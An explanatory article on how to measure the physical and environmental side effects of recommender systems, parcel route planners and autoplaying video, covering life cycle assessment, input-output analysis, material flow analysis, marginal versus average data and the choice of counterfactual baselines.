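# Measuring the physical side effects of recommender and logistics algorithms

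## What these systems optimize and what they leave out

Online shops, parcel carriers, navigation apps and ride-hailing companies all run software that repeatedly chooses whichever option scores best on a set target. A deployed system of this kind is an optimizer, and its objective is the quantity its builders want it to raise or lower, such as purchases per visit or minutes per delivery round. Its choices have physical consequences. A jacket that someone buys because it appeared on their screen has to be made, transported and eventually disposed of, and a van's route determines which streets get its exhaust. Industrial ecology, the field that tracks materials, energy and emissions through an economy, has methods for counting such consequences. Tying them to a particular algorithm is a newer and harder problem, and the first step is to identify what the builders included in the objective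 and what they left out.

### A shop's recommender and a carrier's route planner

A textbook product recommender starts from a table with a row for every customer and a column for every product. The cells hold ratings, clicks or purchases, but most are empty. The algorithm predicts the missing values and shows each customer the few products with the highest predictions. In commerce the objective is usually engagement or sales. *When Personalization Conflicts with Sustainability* (Said, 2026) lists clicks, watch time and conversion rates (the share of visits that end in a purchase). *Designing Sustainability-Aware Recommender Systems* (Rafles, Stenström and Chatzipanagiotou, 2026) describes accuracy and sales as the main targets in online retail.

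Such a table does not record how heavy a product is, where it was made or what its production emitted. Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation*, tested whether this matters. They could find no recommender dataset with carbon figures, so they built one from 5,605 recipes and the ratings of 32,093 users on Food.com, adding the ingredients' emissions from online sources. None of the nine standard algorithms they ran on the ratings favoured low-carbon dishes. Highly rated recipes had much the same spread of emissions as poorly rated ones, so the ratings held no information about carbon. The result may not carry over to shipped goods, and most of the recipes had a small footprint, which limits how far any two algorithms could differ. Still, there is no obvious reason why product ratings would carry more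 information about freight emissions than recipe ratings carry about ingredient emissions.

The physical effects of a recommendation come after the click. Said's main example is fashion, where return rates can exceed 40%. Many customers practise "bracketing": they order several versions of one item, keep one and send back the rest. A recommender that places near-identical items side by side makes this easier, and each extra item counts as a success in the sales figures. Each one also involves production, packaging, a return journey, handling and often disposal, because reselling a returned item can cost more than it brings in. Said bases this argument on other researchers' figures and does not measure how much bracketing recommenders cause. *Recommender Systems for Social Good* (2025) points out that accurate recommendations might instead reduce unnecessary shipments.

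The best-known route planner in the parcel business is ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), which UPS had applied to 10,000 delivery routes by the end of 2013. Fortune (2014) reported that it analysed 200,000 possibilities for each route in about three seconds. Its inputs are chiefly online map data and the driver's pickups and drop-offs, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Debuts Route-Optimization Software Orion*. It minimizes cost while meeting the delivery times UPS has promised. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis of UPS said that cutting one mile per driver per day would save $50 million a year, and cutting one minute would save $14.6 million. Spread over 55,000 routes and about 250 working days, these savings, which all go to UPS, come to about $3.60 a mile and a little over $1 a minute.

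Unlike the recommender, ORION has a physical quantity in its objective, distance driven, because UPS pays for it. UPS says the software cuts 6 to 8 miles from a typical daily route and 100 million miles from the yearly total. FreightWaves' *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t defy the law of physics* repeats these figures, which are arithmetically consistent with each other. The environmental figures warrant more caution. At launch, UPS expected the first 10,000 routes to save 1.5 million gallons of fuel and over 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Fortune later reported the same amounts as savings already made. UPS may therefore have calculated the reported savings from its plan instead of measuring them from fuel records.

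The planner leaves out effects on other people. When a van double-parks, it delays the traffic behind it, and residents breathe its exhaust. The carrier's costs reflect the congestion its vans encounter, but not the delay they cause everyone else. *Assortment Control Unlocks the Value of Dynamic Pricing in Mixed Last-Mile Delivery* (2026), for example, lists congestion and parking among the things that make home delivery expensive for the carrier.

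Delivery planning can also leave out customers' own trips. *Eco-Conscious Customers Behavior in Capacitated Two-Echelon Location-Routing Models for Sustainable Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) compares delivery plans in a computer model that includes both customer and van trips. A plan that minimizes everyone's total distance is only a few kilometres shorter than one that minimizes emissions, and it can pollute substantially more because it uses zero-emission vehicles less. When the plan minimizes only the company's distance, emissions rise steeply. This result comes from a model rather than a real city, but it isolates the mechanism well, since a planner who doesn't count customers' driving has no reason to limit it.

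### Externalities and the question of whose goals count

Economists call an effect an externality when it falls on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it. Most of the effects above are also diffuse, meaning they consist of many small contributions with many causes, spread over many people, places or years. One van adds very little pollution to the air of one street, and its carbon dioxide mixes with everyone else's. Its route is one cause among several, alongside the engine, the customer's order and the layout of the roads, so no resident can prove that the software caused them a loss. The totals are still large. Amazon reported more than 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (all greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) for 2021. Kalisvaart and colleagues compare this with 178.2 million tonnes for the whole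 of the Netherlands. We cannot tell from Amazon's total how much of it exists because of the company's recommendations.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms others. It has social alignment when its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two lies in externalities, the system's effects on people other than its operator. By this standard, ORION appears to have strong direct alignment with UPS, but that alone doesn't establish how it affects the streets it serves.

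In their example, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. If this dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal for his own purposes, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, it is a failure of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both cases. The same distinction applies to returns in online fashion. A shop that pays for return shipping has its own reasons to correct a recommender that drives returns up. But once the shop reaches its most profitable return rate, it has no further reason to act, even though the remaining return journeys still produce exhaust.

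For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires the balance of benefit and harm that society would choose, which need not mean zero externalities. A delivery service that people value may be worth some exhaust, and society accepts plenty of harm between competing firms. Ideal social alignment presupposes a complete social ranking of all outcomes. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining individual preferences can in general produce such a ranking, short of letting one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, under which a system violates social alignment when it makes choices that contradict what people broadly agree on. This helps with measurement, because evidence that one routing policy pollutes clearly more than another, for the same service, may be enough to act on even if nobody can put an agreed price on the difference.

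### Three orders of effect

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes a standard for assessing how digital technology changes emissions in other sectors. *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480* (Bergmark, 2023) defines its terms. First-order effects come from the technology's physical existence, and include the electricity its computers use. Second-order effects come from using the technology. Higher-order effects are the wider changes that follow in consumption patterns, lifestyles and values. The telecoms company Orange, which supports the standard, gives remote working as an example. Fewer commutes are a second-order effect, and a move to working from a second home is a higher-order effect. The first-order effects would come from the laptops and servers used for video calls.

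The first-order effect of a route planner is the electricity used to compute the routes, the second-order is the miles that vans no longer drive, and the third-order is the extra parcels that people send once delivery gets cheaper. The third is a rebound effect, in which increased activity offsets part of an efficiency gain. The net effect is the sum of all three, with savings counted as negative.

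Most published work on "green" recommenders measures only first-order effects, which Kalisvaart and colleagues call the conventional approach. A leading example is *Green Recommender Systems* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 79 papers from the 2013 and 2023 editions of the field's main conference, rebuilt typical experiments with 23 models and 13 datasets, and measured the electricity with a smart plug. Experiments for a deep learning paper emitted roughly three tonnes (the article gives 2,909 kilograms in one place and 3,297 in another), about 42 times as much as those for a paper using older methods. The study is careful, but it measures only the electricity used by researchers' computers. At three tonnes each, the 47 papers from 2023 would together account for about what Amazon emitted in one minute of 2021. Commercial recommenders surely use more electricity, though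 Wegmeth and colleagues consider a global estimate impossible for now. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026), which weighs accuracy against energy use, takes the same approach.

A smaller group of studies looks at the products instead. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the average carbon footprint of recommended items as

$$\text{AvgCarFI} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{1}{|R_u|}\sum_{i \in R_u}\text{CarF}(i)$$

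where U is the set of users, R_u the set of items the system recommends to user u, and CarF(i) the estimated life-cycle emissions of item i. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) similarly trades predicted relevance against the footprint of the recommended products. This is a step towards the second order, but a short one. The formula covers what the shop displays, whether or not anyone buys it, and has no term for what customers would have bought otherwise. A shop could halve its score and still raise total emissions by half, if the cleaner list led people to buy three times as much.

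Research on how recommenders change behaviour gives little attention to physical side effects. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 studies and sorts the outcomes into nine categories, including polarization, inequality and "volume", which includes the quantity people buy. No category covers materials, energy or pollution. According to the survey, platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their users and restrict outsiders' access to the results.

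The literature on AI and the environment also leans heavily toward immediate effects. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, found 523 environmental studies, of which 58% deal with the immediate effects of particular applications and only 11% with systemic (higher-order) effects. Some 82% of the environmental studies are positive about AI, but the share falls to 53% among those on systemic effects. Application studies often examine tools that, unlike a recommender for selling shoes, are meant to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids.

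The final draft of *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), from the European telecoms standards institute ETSI, covers all three orders of effects, though it devotes two of its 36 pages and a worked example to the effects of use. The example, about programmers who write code with AI, describes 7 first-order, 12 second-order and 9 higher-order consequences in words.

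### Emissions in the options on offer

In environmental accounting, embodied emissions are those from making, transporting and disposing of a thing, as opposed to running it. Haider, Rödl and Joosse (2022) extend the idea to information in *Algorithmically embodied emissions*. They argue that the options an algorithm offers or leaves out help to produce the emissions from the choices people then make, and that it may be as fair to attribute those emissions to the platform as to the user.

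Haider and colleagues base their evidence on test searches in Sweden in November 2021 and January 2022. A Google search for "Stockholm Paris" returned flights, fares and a driving map, but no train connections. A search for children's clothes returned shops selling new ones, while finding second-hand clothes, swapping or mending required extra search terms. On Amazon's American site, books denying climate change ranked high among results for "climate change books". These searches document what the systems displayed at a few moments to users who had not logged in. They do not show that anyone flew who would otherwise have taken the train. Haider and colleagues measured no emissions, and they concede that direct effects on decisions remain "elusive". Their concept suggests where to look for emissions, and its claim about responsibility is a moral argument that measuring emissions could not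 settle alone.

*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate has focused on the footprint of AI systems and on AI's uses for environmental ends, and has neglected ordinary applications that increase harm, from oil exploration to targeted advertising. It is a perspective article with no measurements of its own. For oil and gas, it cites an industry estimate that AI and digital tools can cut upstream production costs by 10 to 20%, which does not show how much emissions would change. For advertising, the case closest to a shop's recommender, it cites the claim that targeted marketing raises consumption but gives no figure.

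### The chain a measurement must complete

To estimate how much pollution an algorithm causes, an investigator has to trace how the system changes behaviour, how that behaviour changes physical activity, and how that activity changes pollution, then determine how much of the change in pollution to attribute to the system.

Measuring how a system changes behaviour requires a comparison with what people or drivers would have done without it. The next step is to convert that behaviour, such as placing orders, into physical activity, such as factory output, parcels, returns and kilometres travelled. Life cycle assessment, which adds up resource use and pollution from raw material to disposal, can provide much of what is needed to estimate the pollution from that activity. Deciding how much of the pollution to attribute to the system is a separate task, because the advertiser, the carrier and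 the customer also contributed. The ITU's standard (ITU, 2022) also separates these tasks, covering scenario building and the allocation of effects between organizations under different headings.

A hypothetical example shows how the links interact. Suppose a recommender causes 100,000 extra orders a year, each order adds 2 kilometres of van driving, each kilometre emits 250 grams of carbon dioxide, and the investigator assigns half the result to the recommender. The recommender's share is then 25 tonnes a year, excluding emissions from making the goods. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of two, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 400 tonnes, although errors will often partly cancel. Better emission factors narrow that range only a little when the number of extra orders is a guess. If nobody knows whether the recommender adds orders or prevents them, the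 calculation cannot show even whether emissions rose or fell.

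## How physical accounts turn activity into pollution

Once investigators know how many orders a recommender added, or how many kilometres of driving a route planner removed, they need to convert those orders or kilometres into emissions, resource use and waste. Industrial ecologists have three main methods for this, all older than recommender systems. Life cycle assessment (LCA) follows a product, input-output analysis follows payments between industries, and material flow analysis follows mass.

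### Life cycle assessment

The international standards for life cycle assessment (LCA) divide the work into four steps. In the first, the investigator sets the goal, the boundary (the processes to include) and the functional unit (the service whose pollution the study will measure). For a heating system, *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of heating one square metre to 20°C for a year. A parcel carrier might choose one parcel delivered to one address.

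The second step is the inventory, which lists what each process takes in and puts out. *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Plociennik, Watjanatepin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a balance of mass and energy. In the third step, the investigator uses conversion factors to group the emissions by their effects. A kilogram of methane, for example, warms the climate about as much as 28 kilograms of carbon dioxide over a century. The European Commission's set of factors covers 16 kinds of impact, including climate change. The last step is interpretation, which includes testing how much the result depends on uncertain inputs.

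The inventory is a system of linear equations, with the solution

$$g = B A^{-1} f$$

The vector f lists how much of each product the functional unit requires. The matrix A has a column for each process and a row for each product, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Multiplying the inverse of A by f gives how much each process has to run. The matrix B lists the emissions and resource use per unit of each process, and multiplying B by those amounts gives g, the total for each substance.

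A made-up delivery shows the calculation. Producing a litre of diesel emits 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and driving a van one kilometre burns 0.1 litres and emits 0.25 kilograms. An extra order adds 2 kilometres of driving, so

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is 0.2 litres of diesel production and 2 kilometres of driving. The exhaust contributes 0.5 kilograms and the fuel supply 0.12, for a total of 0.62 kilograms. Two processes can be calculated without matrices, but a real inventory can have thousands, many of which depend on each other. Steelmaking uses electricity, for instance, and power stations use steel. Inverting the matrix accounts for all these circular dependencies at once.

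Some processes serve several products at once, as when one server runs many programs. The investigator then divides the pollution among the products using a rule called an allocation key. For network equipment, a typical key is the volume of data, according to Ligozat and colleagues. This is a reasonable way to divide a known total, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to predict how much pollution extra data will cause.

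### Input-output analysis

An LCA usually leaves out suppliers such as the carrier's insurer and the warehouse's cleaning firm, because they fall outside its boundary. Input-output analysis includes them, because it starts from tables of the trade between all the industries in an economy. It is less detailed, however, since a single row may stand for an entire industry.

Let x be the output of each industry in dollars and y the amount that final customers buy. Industries also buy from each other. The matrix A, which is different from the one in LCA, records these purchases: the entry in row i and column j is the number of dollars that industry j spends on the products of industry i to produce one dollar of its own output. Total output has to cover both kinds of purchase, so x = Ax + y, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. If q lists each industry's direct emissions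 per dollar of output, total emissions e are

$$e = q\,(I - A)^{-1} y$$

Take an economy with two industries, manufacturing and retail, in that order, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

Manufacturing emits 0.5 kilograms per dollar and retail 0.1, and customers spend 100 dollars in shops. The inverse is

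$$(I - A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.267 \\ 0.4 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sale therefore requires 26.7 dollars of manufacturing output and 120 dollars of retail output, and causes about 25.3 kilograms of emissions. Going through the supply chain one round at a time leads to the same answer:

| Round | Manufacturing output ($) | Retail output ($) | Emissions (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale itself | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
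| Suppliers to the shop | 20 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Their suppliers | 4 | 7 | 2.7 |
| The next round | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| All later rounds | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 26.7 | 120 | 25.3 |

The shop directly emits only 10 of the sale's 25.3 kilograms. A retailer that reported just its own heating and vans would leave out the other 15.3 kilograms.

The same 100 dollars spent directly on manufacturing would cause 64 kilograms. Official tables usually count only a shop's mark-up as retail output and assign the goods themselves to the industry that made them. So if half the price of a 100-dollar jacket is mark-up, the estimate is about 45 kilograms. Putting the whole price in the retail row gives a much lower figure.

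Input-output analysis has two limitations for studying recommenders. It measures activity in money, so a jacket at half price appears to cause half the pollution, even if the factory made it the same way. It also treats all the products of an industry alike, so the result does not change if a recommender moves customers from a heavy coat to a light one at the same price. Life cycle assessment (LCA) can distinguish the two coats, and investigators often combine the methods, using LCA for the main processes and input-output tables for the rest.

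### Material flow analysis

Material flow analysis rests on the conservation of mass. For any system with a clear boundary, such as a warehouse, a household or a country, and over any period,

$$\sum_i F_i^{\text{in}} = \sum_j F_j^{\text{out}} + \Delta S$$

where each F is a flow of material into or out of the system, in tonnes, and ΔS is the change in the stock inside it. The equation works well as a check on records. Suppose an online clothing shop takes in 1,000 tonnes of new goods in a year, its customers keep 700 tonnes, and the warehouse holds 50 tonnes more at the end of the year than at the start. The other 250 tonnes must have left some other way, perhaps to a discounter or an incinerator, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Sales figures alone would never reveal them.

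The stock term also matters for timing. If a recommender leads people to buy more clothes, the extra garments may stay in wardrobes for years before anyone throws them away, so little of the effect would appear in this year's waste. The balance alone doesn't measure harm, because it counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of pesticide. An investigator needs the conversion factors of an LCA to translate tonnes into impacts.

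### Average and marginal data

An attributional LCA assigns a share of existing pollution to a product, usually using average data. A consequential LCA estimates how a decision changes total pollution. This requires marginal data, which describe the processes that respond to the change.

Suppose a van drives 80 kilometres to deliver 100 parcels. An attributional study can assign each parcel 0.8 kilometres, so that the shares add up to the whole round. A consequential study compares the round with and without a particular parcel. Leaving out a parcel might save 50 metres if the van already stops next door, or 10 kilometres if the parcel is the only delivery to an outlying village. These savings need not add up to 80 kilometres. They also depend on the size of the change, since removing one parcel shortens a round, but removing a hundred may mean the van is not needed.

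An investigator needs a consequential estimate to find out what an algorithm causes. Many studies use average data instead, which are much easier to get. How much this matters depends on how closely the average and marginal figures agree.

### Autoplaying video and the electricity of networks

Physical accounts of internet traffic differ widely. The usual calculation multiplies gigabytes by a fixed amount of electricity per gigabyte. A common 2020 value for modern fixed-line networks is 0.0065 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. Mytton warns in *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon* that some people instead use a 2015 figure from the same research that is about nine times as high.

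In *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume* (Journal of Industrial Ecology), Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin (2024) argue that energy use does not rise in line with traffic, so multiplying gigabytes by a fixed number of kilowatt-hours cannot give accurate estimates for real networks. Operators build for peak demand and leave the equipment on day and night, so it draws nearly the same power whether or not anyone is streaming. In measurements that Mytton reproduces from Malmodin's earlier work, streaming Netflix for an hour raised the power use of a household's broadband connection by only 0.2 watts.

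Mytton and colleagues prefer a power model, which separates the constant baseload from the part that varies with traffic. Carbon Trust's *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021) applies both this model and the average method. Netflix provided seed funding for the work, but the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, had editorial control. An hour of high-definition video uses about 3 gigabytes of data, so the average method assigns it about 20 watt-hours of network electricity. In the power model, the variable part is 0.03 watts per megabit per second in the core network, plus 0.02 watts for each percent of the household's line capacity in use. The video runs at 6.67 megabits per second and takes up about 9% of a typical line, so an extra hour on a home connection adds just under 0.4 watt-hours, about a fiftieth of the average method's figure.

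This affects claims about autoplay, which starts a video without a click. In *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism*, Bonfils and Becker (2026) had an automated browser scroll through the main feed of X (formerly Twitter) for about five minutes, 100 times, and did the same on Mastodon, a non-commercial alternative. X sent about 118 megabytes more per session, which was 86% of its total traffic, and they believe autoplaying short videos account for most of the difference. They scaled the extra data up to the 8 billion minutes that users spend on X each day, then multiplied it by 0.0591 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte and by the average carbon intensity of the world's electricity. If the main feed represents typical use, the result is at least 1.47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. A more cautious estimate, based mainly on scrolling through a single news outlet's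 feed, is 124,000 tonnes.

About 30% of the larger figure, or 440,000 tonnes, comes from the core network, and the rest from data centres. With the Carbon Trust's marginal parameters, the same extra traffic would cause roughly 3,000 tonnes of network emissions if everyone used X at home on a fixed line, and about 85,000 if everyone used a 4G mobile network. Both cases are extremes, and the parameters describe efficient European networks. Bonfils and Becker acknowledge that a linear conversion suits only rough approximations, but they call their figures a lower bound because they leave out processing and storage. That claim is hard to defend because the method may overstate the network's short-run response several times over.

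Home and mobile networks differ because a mobile base station needs noticeably more power when it sends more data, about 1.5 watts per megabit per second in the Carbon Trust's model. Moving from the lowest to the highest data setting on a phone multiplies network emissions by more than six, while moving from standard definition to 4K on a home line adds only 26%. In slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Manner objects to dismissing all energy-per-gigabyte figures as nonsense. Radio capacity is finite, operators plan around data volumes, and their energy use can be calculated from those volumes.

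For home viewing, autoplay's larger effect is on the screen's electricity use. The Carbon Trust's European average for an hour of streaming is 188 watt-hours, of which the screen uses 86, the router 71, the network 20, set-top boxes and similar devices 10, and data centres 1. If autoplay keeps a television on for an hour longer than its owner intended, the screen uses extra electricity, but the router and network would have been running anyway, so the extra hour adds about 97 watt-hours, roughly half the average. If the owner would otherwise have watched something else on the same screen, autoplay adds almost nothing.

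These small marginal figures hold only while the network's capacity stays the same. When peak traffic approaches the limit, operators install more equipment, which also draws power around the clock. The Carbon Trust compares this to a bus service, where one more passenger hardly changes the fuel bill but enough extra passengers lead the operator to add another bus. It also asks whether the power model is fair, since a service that drives up the peak may be responsible for much of the baseload. *Energy consumption of data transfer* (Guennebaud and Bugeau, 2024) describes a model in which higher video resolution raises the network's total energy use even as energy per gigabyte falls.

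Past trends do not show how large this long-run effect is. Mytton cites the telecoms company Telefónica, whose traffic more than tripled after 2016 while its network energy use fell by 2.4%. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, found that data traffic grew about 80-fold between 2007 and 2023, while the digital sector's electricity use grew only 1.4-fold. Electricity use did not rise in proportion to traffic, but equipment also became far more efficient over the same period, so these figures cannot show how much electricity the networks would have used if traffic had stayed flat.

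The power model also needs better testing. In a check against a handful of operators, it accounted for about 60% of the energy they reported for fixed networks and 70% for mobile networks. Individual mobile results ranged from 33% to 125%. If the missing energy varies with traffic, the marginal figures above are too low.

A study published by Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, suggests limiting techniques that hold users' attention, and gives a ban on autoplay as an example. An amendment from the Socialist group in the Assemblée nationale proposed to prohibit the automatic loading and playing of online videos. On the evidence here, such a ban could save electricity on mobile networks and on screens that only autoplay keeps on, and perhaps reduce the need for new capacity over several years. A forecast that multiplies home broadband traffic by average electricity use per unit of data would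 predict savings that mostly would not occur, at least at first.

### Comparing a system with and without AI

Ligozat and colleagues extend LCA to AI systems that are meant to help the environment. They distinguish the AI service, which is the sensors, servers and other digital equipment, from the AI solution, which is the whole application. In their main example the solution is a building with automated heating control. They compare it with a reference application that does the same job without AI:

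$$\Delta(M_2 \mid M_1) = \text{LCA}(M_2) - \text{LCA}(M_1)$$

M₁ is the ordinary building and M₂ is the building with AI. Each LCA produces a list of impacts, such as greenhouse gases and water use. When M₁'s impacts are subtracted from M₂'s, a negative entry means the AI system reduces that impact. Because M₂ includes the digital equipment, the comparison covers first- and second-order effects together. It also includes physical changes that a meter on the servers would not measure, such as the added air resistance from a laser scanner on the roof of a self-driving car.

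Ligozat and colleagues deliberately keep the impacts separate. An earlier proposal for weighing the costs and benefits of AI models expressed everything in dollars, which allows unlike effects to cancel out. A wildlife protection project could then look worse because of the electricity it used, and the total would not show how much wildlife it had protected.

Few researchers had made the full comparison. Ligozat and colleagues examined papers cited in a large review of machine learning for climate change and found that about half contained no environmental evaluation. None counted the impacts of the AI service itself. The team also describes a study of smart thermostats, from outside that review, that came closer. It found that the devices almost always needed less energy over their whole life than they saved in heating, but it left out the computing needed to learn when people were at home.

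The method suits a route planner. UPS has to deliver the same parcels by the same promised times with or without ORION, so M₁ and M₂ perform the same function, and most of the difference is kilometres driven. A recommender is harder to assess because it may change how much people buy. If the functional unit is one jacket, a jacket bought after a recommendation has the same footprint as an identical one found by searching, and the comparison shows little except the servers' electricity use. Extra jackets count if the functional unit is one customer's clothing for a year, but the investigator then has to know how many jackets the customer would have bought in each case, which LCA provides no way to find out.

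Some uses of AI may have no M₁. Plociennik and colleagues point out that AI creates demand for things people did not do before, such as generating images from a written prompt.

The comparison also assumes that everything else stays equal, so Ligozat and colleagues say that its results show only a technical potential. Once millions of people use a system, its demand for lithium or cobalt might lead to new mines that pollute more per tonne than existing ones. They conclude that large deployments call for consequential LCA, although their own framework is attributional. Plociennik and colleagues agree that consequential LCA would be preferable for AI, but consider it not yet mature enough to use in practice. An investigator who wants to know what a widely used optimizer changes therefore has to develop part of the method.

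### Tracing computing into the oil industry

Input-output tables already record which industries buy digital products, so they seem to offer a shortcut. In *Counting own goals*, Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026) used EXIOBASE3, a database of linked tables for the world's regions, to examine what the digital sector supplied to oil and gas from 2000 to 2022.

On average, 2% of the digital sector's annual supply by value went to oil and gas. The amount more than doubled, from 20 billion to 48 billion (the article calls these dollars, although the tables are in euros). In 2022 it was about four times what the digital sector supplied to renewable and nuclear energy. Digital purchases did not fall with oil prices in the 2010s, which is consistent with oil companies buying technology to cut costs.

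The categories are broad. The digital sector here includes photocopiers, television sets, printing and post, and the oil and gas sector includes power stations that burn oil or gas. The fourfold comparison uses absolute amounts, without adjusting for the size of the two energy sectors.

Roussilhe and colleagues state that these data do not show that digital products increase oil production. They used only the money tables and left EXIOBASE3's emissions data for later work. The emissions data would not answer the question either, because the input-output formula traces a purchase back to its suppliers. It could estimate the pollution from making the computers that an oil company buys, but not the effect of those computers on the company's output. If software helps a firm extract more oil, the entries in A or y change, and researchers have to estimate that change before they apply the formula.

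Roussilhe and colleagues estimated emissions for individual cases. Microsoft had said that its sensors and cloud software could raise the output of XTO Energy, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil, by 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Allowing for 15% downtime and 432 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, they estimate 6.7 million tonnes for that year, equal to 43% of Microsoft's 2024 footprint on one common measure. The 50,000-barrel figure is a forecast from Microsoft, the supplier. The result also assumes that no other producer pumps less in response, which only a model of the wider economy could test.

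Roussilhe and colleagues' second case, on oil refining, relies on a weaker conversion. They divided the refiner Valero's yearly emissions by its profit, which gives about 11.7 kilograms per dollar, and multiplied this by the 5 to 50 million dollars that cloud software might save the company, to get 58,000 to 583,000 tonnes of potential extra emissions. But a dollar saved through faster laboratory tests need not lead to more refining, since the company could pay it out to shareholders. As with electricity per gigabyte, the calculation uses an average when it needs the emissions caused by each additional dollar.

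The XTO case shows how well these methods work once the change in activity is known. Published tables give the emissions of a barrel of oil, a litre of diesel or a dollar of retail sales, with error margins that are open to debate, but no table has a row for an algorithm. The closest category in EXIOBASE3 is "computer and related activities", which would group a recommender with payroll software, and a system that a shop writes for itself is not a purchase from another industry. So the change in activity has to come from evidence about behaviour.

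*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations increased viewing time by 0.37%, or 3.7 extra hours for every 1,000 hours watched. At the Carbon Trust's European average of 56 grams an hour, the extra viewing comes to about 210 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, and perhaps half as much using the marginal figures for home viewing. The grams per hour can be calculated without knowing anything about recommenders, but measuring the extra hours required an experiment on Netflix's customers.

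## Choosing what would have happened without the system

A baseline is a description of what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe it, because a carrier's vans drive only one set of routes on any day, so investigators must choose a baseline and then estimate it. Two careful investigators can use the same fuel records and still disagree about whether a system helped, because they chose different baselines.

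### Five baselines for one route planner

In an invented example, a parcel carrier replaces its routing software, and its vans emit 950 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the following year, down from 1,000 the year before. The number of parcels has grown by 4%, so with the old software the vans would have emitted about 1,040 tonnes. If the drivers had planned their own rounds, the total would have been 1,150. It would have been 930 with the best product on the market, and 900 with the carrier's own planner set to minimize emissions instead of cost.

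| Baseline | Question | Baseline emissions (tonnes) | Effect of the new planner (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions before deployment | Have emissions changed since last year? | 1,000 | −50 |
| No system | What difference does routing software make? | 1,150 | −200 |
| Previous algorithm | What did the upgrade change? | 1,040 | −90 |
| Best available alternative | Could the carrier have bought something cleaner? | 930 | +20 |
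| Same system, different objective | What does minimizing cost instead of emissions add? | 900 | +50 |

Every row is correct, so the carrier could truthfully announce a saving of 200 tonnes while a campaigner complained, also truthfully, about 50 tonnes of avoidable pollution.

Conditions before deployment are the easiest baseline because the records already exist, but the comparison mixes the planner's effect with everything else that changed. Here it understates the saving by 40 tonnes because the number of parcels grew, and in a recession it would overstate the saving. The GHG Management Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) likewise separates inventory accounting, which tracks emissions over time, from consequential accounting, which uses a counterfactual.

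Google uses a before-and-after comparison for Green Light, a project that advises cities on traffic light timing. It analyses vehicle movements for at least three weeks before and after a change. Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025) estimates that Green Light reduced stops by about 9% and fuel use by about 15% at 83 Brazilian intersections. School holidays or roadworks could also change traffic between the two periods. A comparison with similar intersections that kept their old timing would help to rule this out, but Google's description of the method does not mention one.

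A shop without a recommender still has to show its products in some order, so a "no system" baseline has to specify what replaces the recommender. A list of bestsellers, an alphabetical list and a bare search box would each lead to different purchases, and the bestseller list is arguably a recommender itself. An evaluator using this baseline can also credit one product with what software in general achieves, since a carrier that had not bought one planner would probably have bought another.

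Companies routinely use the previous algorithm as the baseline when they test a new version on some of their customers. That baseline suits the decision whether to release the update, but it can hide a large effect that builds up in small steps. If ten successive updates each increase orders by 2%, orders rise by about 22% in total, but each test shows only 2% because its baseline already includes the earlier updates.

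Comparing a system with the best available alternative helps a buyer choose between products, but it is a poor test of harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theoretical work on AI risk usually compares a system with the best possible one, even though a system can fall short of that and still do good. They place the threshold between beneficial and detrimental at the "baseline value", the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. By that standard the carrier's planner is beneficial, even though a rival product would have saved another 20 tonnes.

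Changing only the objective isolates the effect of what the builders chose to optimize. The comparison in the delivery-planning model described earlier was of this kind. The investigator has to keep the service the same in each case, or a planner could seem to pollute less only because it delivers half the parcels a day late. Even then, the alternative may cost so much that no carrier would have run it.

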